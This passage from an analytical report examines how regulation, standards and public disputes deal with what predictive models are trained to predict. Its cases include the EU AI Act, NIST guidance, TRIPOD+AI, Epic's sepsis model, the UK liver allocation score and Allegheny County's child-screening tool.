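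This is the closest the Act comes to a power to order a change of target. Its data requirements cover assumptions about what the data measure, so a notified body could in principle refuse a device because its labels were a poor stand-in for the condition. Refusing one over patients missing from the data or careless labelling would be easier, because assessors can establish those faults without deciding which outcome is best. The maker might also satisfy the assessors with better data on the same outcome.

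The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and credit systems without a new act of Parliament. It would have to consider how well self-assessment was working and whether notified bodies had the capacity to do the assessments.

### The new dates and the unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. Those for hiring and credit systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in medical devices and other regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. It also acknowledged that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

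Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor can therefore launch a hiring model in November 2027 and go on selling it without ever writing an Annex IV file. Switching from appraisals to call scores would probably count as a significant change, so a vendor that improved its target this way would have to comply with the whole Act, which gives vendors a reason to keep the target they have. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

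CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the technical standards, which could settle how much a provider has to prove. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume that a provider that follows the standard meets the matching parts of the Act. A provider can choose another method but has to describe it in the file.

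In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed the quality management standard as published. The two standards that matter most for targets, on bias and dataset quality, were still in development. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a standard that gets a positive response at consultation. They will address comments from that consultation in the next version, so an objection that the first version neglected the target might have to wait until then.

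The bias standard's scope is promising in one respect, because it includes bias from design choices as well as from data. But StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes that scope as including bias that is "unwanted" according to the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system. If the specification is to predict appraisals, a vendor could argue that lower scores for part-time staff are what it specified. A good standard would close that gap by requiring the provider to specify the construct too. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published non-binding advice on Article 10 in its *Data and data governance guideline*.

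Medical devices may never come fully under these rules. The amendment requires the European Commission to identify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equal protection and the AI Act's duties can be reduced. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members earn money from such checks, but the reform could remove the outside reviewer from the one sector where the Act routinely provides one.

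### Voluntary standards in the United States and in medical research

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", NIST recommends that organisations identify and document scientific integrity issues, including how they selected their data and "construct validation". In an appendix, NIST warns that the ground truth for an AI system may not exist or be available.

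Construct validation is the right concept, and in some ways a stronger one than the EU's "assumptions", because it means collecting evidence. A firm that took it seriously would do something like the call-centre comparison. But NIST's framework lists it among many other items and sets no minimum for it, and NIST doesn't inspect anyone's work. The framework gains legal force only when a law refers to it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, offered a defence to companies that followed the framework and had found and fixed their own violations.

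TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024 for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Under its 27-item checklist, researchers should define the outcome and its time horizon, explain how and when they assessed it, say why they chose it, and report whether they assessed it the same way across sociodemographic groups. If the outcome depends on someone's judgement, they should also describe the people who made that judgement. The 2015 version included the definition but not the rationale or the comparison across groups.

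A paper that followed the checklist would disclose almost everything a reviewer needs to start questioning a target. The item on groups could still miss a problem like the one in the care-management algorithm. Insurers recorded every patient's costs from claims in the same way, so a researcher could truthfully report that the method was consistent across groups, even though Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same costs.

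The checklist applies to papers rather than products, and many hospital tools never appear in a paper. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers on machine-learning prediction models against the 2015 version and found that the median paper met only 39% of the applicable requirements. That figure covers all the requirements, so compliance with those on defining the outcome may have been higher or lower.

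| | EU AI Act: hiring and credit, from December 2027 | EU AI Act: medical devices, from August 2028 | NIST framework | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm disclose the target? | Yes, on the natural reading, in a file that authorities can request | Yes, on the same reading, to the notified body | No | Researchers should, in the paper |
| Must the firm justify it? | It must record its rationale and assumptions | The same, and an outside body examines them | It should document construct validation | Researchers should give their rationale |
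| Does anyone compare it with alternatives? | Not as a rule | Not as a rule | Not as a rule | Not as a rule |
| Can the regulator order a change? | Authorities can order a provider to correct a breach or withdraw the system | The notified body can refuse a certificate, and a breach of the data rules means retraining | No | No, though a journal can reject the paper |

### Whether documentation improves targets

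The obvious objection to Annex IV is that it will produce documents rather than better targets. A vendor with a finished product has a strong incentive to describe its target as sensible, and under self-assessment it also decides whether the description is good enough. Consultants will sell templates, and a language model can draft a fluent rationale for any target, including appraisal scores, in a minute. Small firms will spend staff time on this paperwork that they might have spent collecting data on a better outcome.

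The experiments on target selection support part of this objection. Students who had shifted towards easily predicted targets still rated them as moderately relevant, and analysts in the farming trial mostly gave the AI agent's reasons as their own. People like these could fill in Annex IV in good faith and still record a justification that came after the choice. New York City's hiring law gives another reason for doubt, since few of the employers investigators checked had published an audit.

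But some of the field evidence points the other way. The radiology managers learned from a table in a regulatory filing who had labelled one tool's images, which helped them understand the tool's accuracy figure. At CarCorp, where the target shifted over months of meetings, a short record of each change would have shown a newcomer what the company had given up. Annex IV requires providers to document the steps taken in developing a system, so a careful provider would keep such a record as the work went on, but the Act doesn't prevent providers from reconstructing it at the end.

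A written rationale for choosing a target variable limits what a firm can claim later. If a call-centre vendor records in 2028 that appraisals measure how well staff solve customers' problems, it can't easily tell a court in 2030 that it wanted people who accept extra shifts. The record therefore has some value even if someone first reads it two years later.

The objection is therefore strongest against documentation that nobody reads and that has no consequences, which may describe many hiring and credit files. An authority could check this with little effort by requesting the files for 20 hiring models, counting how many identify a recorded outcome, and asking the remaining providers to supply one. It will have to wait until December 2027 at the earliest, because providers of hiring models are not required to have a file before then.

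## Public disputes over what a deployed model predicts

Until the EU's technical files exist, outsiders will mostly learn what a model predicts when somebody objects to it in court, in a journal or in the press.

### Fifteen enforcement actions

Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, collected US legal actions over biased algorithms. They searched two legal databases for documents that mentioned algorithms at least three times alongside discrimination or bias, and got 88 results, including duplicates. They then searched Google, government websites and a third database for cases missing from those results. They excluded cases in which the algorithm was incidental or discrimination was asserted without support. By May 2025 they had 15 cases, ranging from a 2001 lawsuit against the insurer Allstate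 to a 2024 complaint about software that screens people who want to view rental homes.

Chien and colleagues give a one-sentence summary of the allegations in each case. By those summaries, ten complaints are mainly about how a system treated a group, such as women who applied for the Apple Card. Four are about a particular rule or a missing or unfair input, such as the use of criminal records to screen tenants. The last is about false matches by facial recognition software in Rite Aid's shops. None of the summaries mentions an objection to the recorded outcome that a model predicts.

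The true number may not be zero, because a one-sentence summary can omit relevant details. The summary for *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, omits Mobley's allegation that one tool learns from employers' past rejections. The lawsuit against State Farm could also come to involve the choice of target variable. The homeowners ask whether an equally valid way of processing claims would harm Black policyholders less, and using a model that predicts a different outcome might be such a way.

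Tenants who sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, came close to challenging the target of its score but challenged an input instead. They argued that the score relied on credit history even for people with housing vouchers, although a voucher guarantees that the landlord receives rent. If a public agency is paying, an applicant's old credit card debts are little help in predicting whether the rent will arrive. SafeRent agreed to a $2.28 million settlement and to change how it screens voucher holders, including who gets a score. The settlement did not determine what a score for tenants should predict.

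Targets may come up so rarely because, in a discrimination case, they matter only once the defendant has to justify the model. At least six of the 15 cases settled, and settlements usually come before a court has examined that justification. Chien and colleagues also list five problems they want researchers to solve for investigators. One is how to find a less discriminatory but equally accurate algorithm, which again leaves the target fixed.

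The review covers only discrimination claims, and its search ended two months before Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest, the student lender accused of training a model on past underwriters' decisions. Chien and colleagues cite *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* but don't count it among the 15. That class action concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, and the families' main complaint is that the insurer used its estimates to override doctors. A model of this kind could also have a target problem if it learned from how long past patients stayed in care, because its labels would include stays that an insurer had cut short.

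Three other disputes, none of which began as a lawsuit, were more directly about the target.

### Epic's definition of sepsis

Epic Systems supplies medical records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. For the model, Epic chose to count patients as having sepsis if their hospital had billed for it, and to date the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics.

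Suppose a patient develops sepsis at 2 pm and a doctor orders antibiotics at 6 pm. The label puts the onset at 6 pm, so an alert at 5 pm counts as an hour's warning even though it came three hours after the sepsis began. If nobody notices the sepsis and the hospital never bills for it, the patient's label is 0. The model would learn to give low scores to the patients doctors overlook, who are the ones an alert could help most.

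Karandeep Singh, a doctor who chaired a University of Michigan committee on machine learning, made this objection in 2021. He had become curious about tools whose vendors disclosed little about them, including the one his hospital had licensed. Singh and colleagues tested Epic's model on about 38,000 hospital stays, using a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and excluding scores from after a clinician had stepped in. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

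Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

The lower AUC doesn't measure the effect of the target alone, because Singh's team also used new patients from a different hospital. A later test by Kamran and colleagues is better evidence that the model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions. The model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment began. Singh said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients. He didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating.

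Epic replied that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and that the Michigan team had set the alert threshold low, which produces more false alarms. The best evidence for a benefit is a before-and-after study in which patients with sepsis had 44% lower odds of dying in hospital after the alerts began. The study has the same weakness as the model. It used billing codes to identify those patients, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose and bill for milder cases, the death rate would fall even if nobody got better care.

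The FDA had not reviewed the model, so each hospital decided whether to keep using it, and Epic decided whether to change its target. In 2022 Epic released a second version that predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), a spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 hadn't existed when the company developed its first model, and that doctors at leading hospitals had helped it choose the new definition. Epic had started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The study therefore probably didn't prompt the project, though it may have influenced the result.

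Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions of Epic's model at four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC, at 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. However, the test used Sepsis-3 labels, which favour the new version because it was trained on them. Epic had also switched to a more flexible algorithm, and each hospital had adjusted the new version to its own patients, so the new target may account for only part of the gain.

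Dutta and colleagues checked the second version against three definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The definitions were Sepsis-3, one based on the measure Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and one the CDC uses to track sepsis nationally.

| Definition of sepsis | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
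| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Medicare-based | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| CDC | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The same scores look excellent or only good depending on the definition of sepsis. A hospital that read only the AUC would conclude that the model was best at predicting the Medicare-based outcome, which it wasn't trained to predict. The share of flags that are correct is highest under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more patients as septic. Dutta and colleagues tested one model against three definitions and didn't train a model for each, so they can't show which patients a model with a different target would have flagged.

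Sepsis-3 may not be the right target either, because its onset time depends on when certain criteria appear in the record, and a doctor might want to treat the patient earlier or later. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) describes a survey that tested this by asking 153 clinicians when they would treat patients in cases based on real records. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still running the first version, with the original target, in August 2025.

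### Five years of survival after a liver transplant

In March 2018, the UK began offering most livers from brain-dead donors according to a score. The aims, as set out in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, were to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant is the public body responsible for the scheme, and its Liver Advisory Group writes the allocation policy. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as:

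score = predicted five-year survival with this liver − predicted five-year survival without a transplant

The formula avoids a common fault in targets because it specifies what happens to the patient with and without the intervention. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who were behind the scheme, simulated who would have received livers under three ranking methods. These ranked patients by survival on the waiting list, by survival after a transplant, or by the difference between the two. Both survival estimates cover five years, so the comparison couldn't show the effect of a longer period.

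The five-year limit matters most for young patients. Take two invented patients who could both use the same liver.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Full gain | 27 | 11 |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The younger patient would gain 16 more years from a transplant than the older one, but the score ranks the older patient first. Attia and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in the scheme's real predictions. Without a transplant, median predicted survival was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. With a transplant, it was 1,599 days for older patients and 1,573 for younger ones. The predictions are capped at five years, or 1,826 days, so the figure for younger patients could not have been much higher.

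Seven patient groups responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) when NHS Blood and Transplant was reviewing the scheme in April 2025. They asked the agency to give more weight to years of life beyond the five-year limit, reconsider how the score treats age, and take account of quality of life on the waiting list. Their evidence included accounts from one patient who had waited more than three years and become too ill to work, and another who had made plans for suicide. A score based on survival counts two years of that kind of life the same as two healthy years.

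The patient groups acknowledge that the five-year limit had a practical justification, since there wasn't enough longer-term data when the scheme began. Helping the 65-year-old first is also reasonable to argue for, because that patient will probably die within a year without a transplant, while the 30-year-old may live long enough to receive another liver. The argument is weaker if younger patients are passed over each time a liver becomes available.

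The scheme's results don't resolve the dispute. In the years before it began, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Survival a year after transplant hasn't changed significantly. Neither figure measures how many years of life the scheme has gained or lost beyond the five-year limit.

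NHS Blood and Transplant has adjusted the score several times. It updated the statistical estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped giving weight to whether a patient was already in hospital. According to PSC Support's *Response to the NLOS Review*, the formal review then recommended that a revised scheme should not use age at all. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties, strongly backed the recommendation.

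Age is a feature, though, and the five-year limit is part of the target. Removing age would probably make the score worse at predicting five-year survival, because age helps to predict it. It could still improve the ranking if the five-year figure understates what young patients gain. But the score still wouldn't count years six to thirty for the 30-year-old, and other features that vary with age might restore some of the gap. A longer period would address the problem more directly, but the predictions would be less certain.

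### Removal from home as a sign of harm

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a predictive model since August 2016 to help staff decide which calls about possible child neglect to investigate. A university team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan developed it with the county. The original version combined two models, one predicting whether the county would remove a child from home within two years and the other whether someone would report the child again. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan and Jiang, 2019) reports that the county brought in a second version, with a different target outcome, in December 2018. The county now says a high score means a high chance of future removal.

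Supporters and critics of Allegheny County's removal model describe what it predicts in different terms. The county's *Methodology V2* (2019) describes the model as predicting whether a child will have a safety problem so serious that removal is necessary. *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes it as predicting whether the agency will place the child in foster care. The ACLU is describing the outcome recorded in the data, which the county treats as a measure of the need for removal. The county's wording is accurate only if its staff remove the children who need removal and no others.

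A model trained to predict whether a child will be removed from home will learn caseworkers' mistakes if their removal decisions don't reflect the danger to the child. For example, two children may be in equal danger, one from a family that the agency visits often and one from a family it has never met. Caseworkers are more likely to see a problem in the first home and remove that child, which would give the first child a label of 1 and the second a label of 0. The model then gives higher scores to families like the first, so more of them are investigated, and some of those investigations end in removals that later become labels. A child who was badly hurt at home could still have a label of 0 if nobody noticed.

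The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians, published their audit as *The Devil is in the Details*. It argued that choices the developers had presented as technical were matters of policy. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* reports that the tool could discriminate against parents with disabilities, and that some of its inputs mark a family permanently. The evidence about disability concerns those inputs, while the objection to removal as a target rests more on reasoning than on measurement, because the county has no complete record of harm to compare with its removals.

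The target has some advantages. The agency records every removal, and a court normally has to approve any lasting removal. The developers also checked the scores against a different outcome, and in 2020 Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries than other children in the referral data. This suggests the scores reflect some danger to children as well as the agency's habits, though injuries are a poor guide to neglect, which often causes no injury.

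Rittenhouse (2026), working with two of the tool's developers, found that the tool reduced racial disparities in which calls staff investigated and in how often children were removed from home. This is good evidence against the claim that the tool made racial disparities worse. But the study compared decisions made with the tool to those staff made before they had it, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on a better measure of harm would do better.

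No regulator had to approve the target. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county arranged its own ethical review and independent evaluation. The ACLU asked the county and the developers to comment on a draft of its analysis but received no response. The county had changed its target years before the ACLU published, and the score still predicts removal.

### How the disputes came to light

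Nobody outside these organisations could order a different target, but outsiders could at least find out what the target was.

| | Epic's sepsis model | UK liver score | Allegheny County's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the organisation disclose the target? | To customers | Yes, publicly | Yes, publicly |
| Did it justify the target? | Briefly, when it changed the definition | Yes, by the scheme's aims | Yes, as a sign of serious harm |
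| Did anyone compare it with alternatives? | Researchers tested one version against three definitions | Yes, but apparently not with a longer period | The original version predicted two outcomes |
| Who could change it? | Epic | NHS Blood and Transplant | The county |

Singh's team could test Epic's model because its hospital was an Epic customer with its own patient records. An academic without that access would have had only Epic's accuracy figures. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* drew on corporate documents to report that Epic was changing its definition of when sepsis begins, but the researchers' data were needed to show why the old definition mattered.

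The liver patients and the ACLU could start from published documents. The patients also knew what the wait was like, which the scheme's records didn't contain. NHS Blood and Transplant had asked for the patients' views as part of its review, so they had a clear route to the people in charge, while the ACLU's audit had none.

Courts have the strongest powers to make an organisation reveal its target, but the lawsuits over hiring software have so far revealed little about the targets used. New York's letter to UnitedHealth relied on a study that researchers had already published.

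These cases can't show how common bad targets are, because disputes become public only when somebody knows what a model predicts, has a reason to object and can get attention. All three models are used in health care or by a public agency, where organisations publish more and researchers can often get records. The lack of a similar dispute over a lender's definition of a bad loan may mean that lenders choose well, or that rejected applicants never learn the definition.

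The public record also leaves out targets that organisations correct or abandon on their own. Outsiders know about CarCorp's case only because a researcher happened to be working there.
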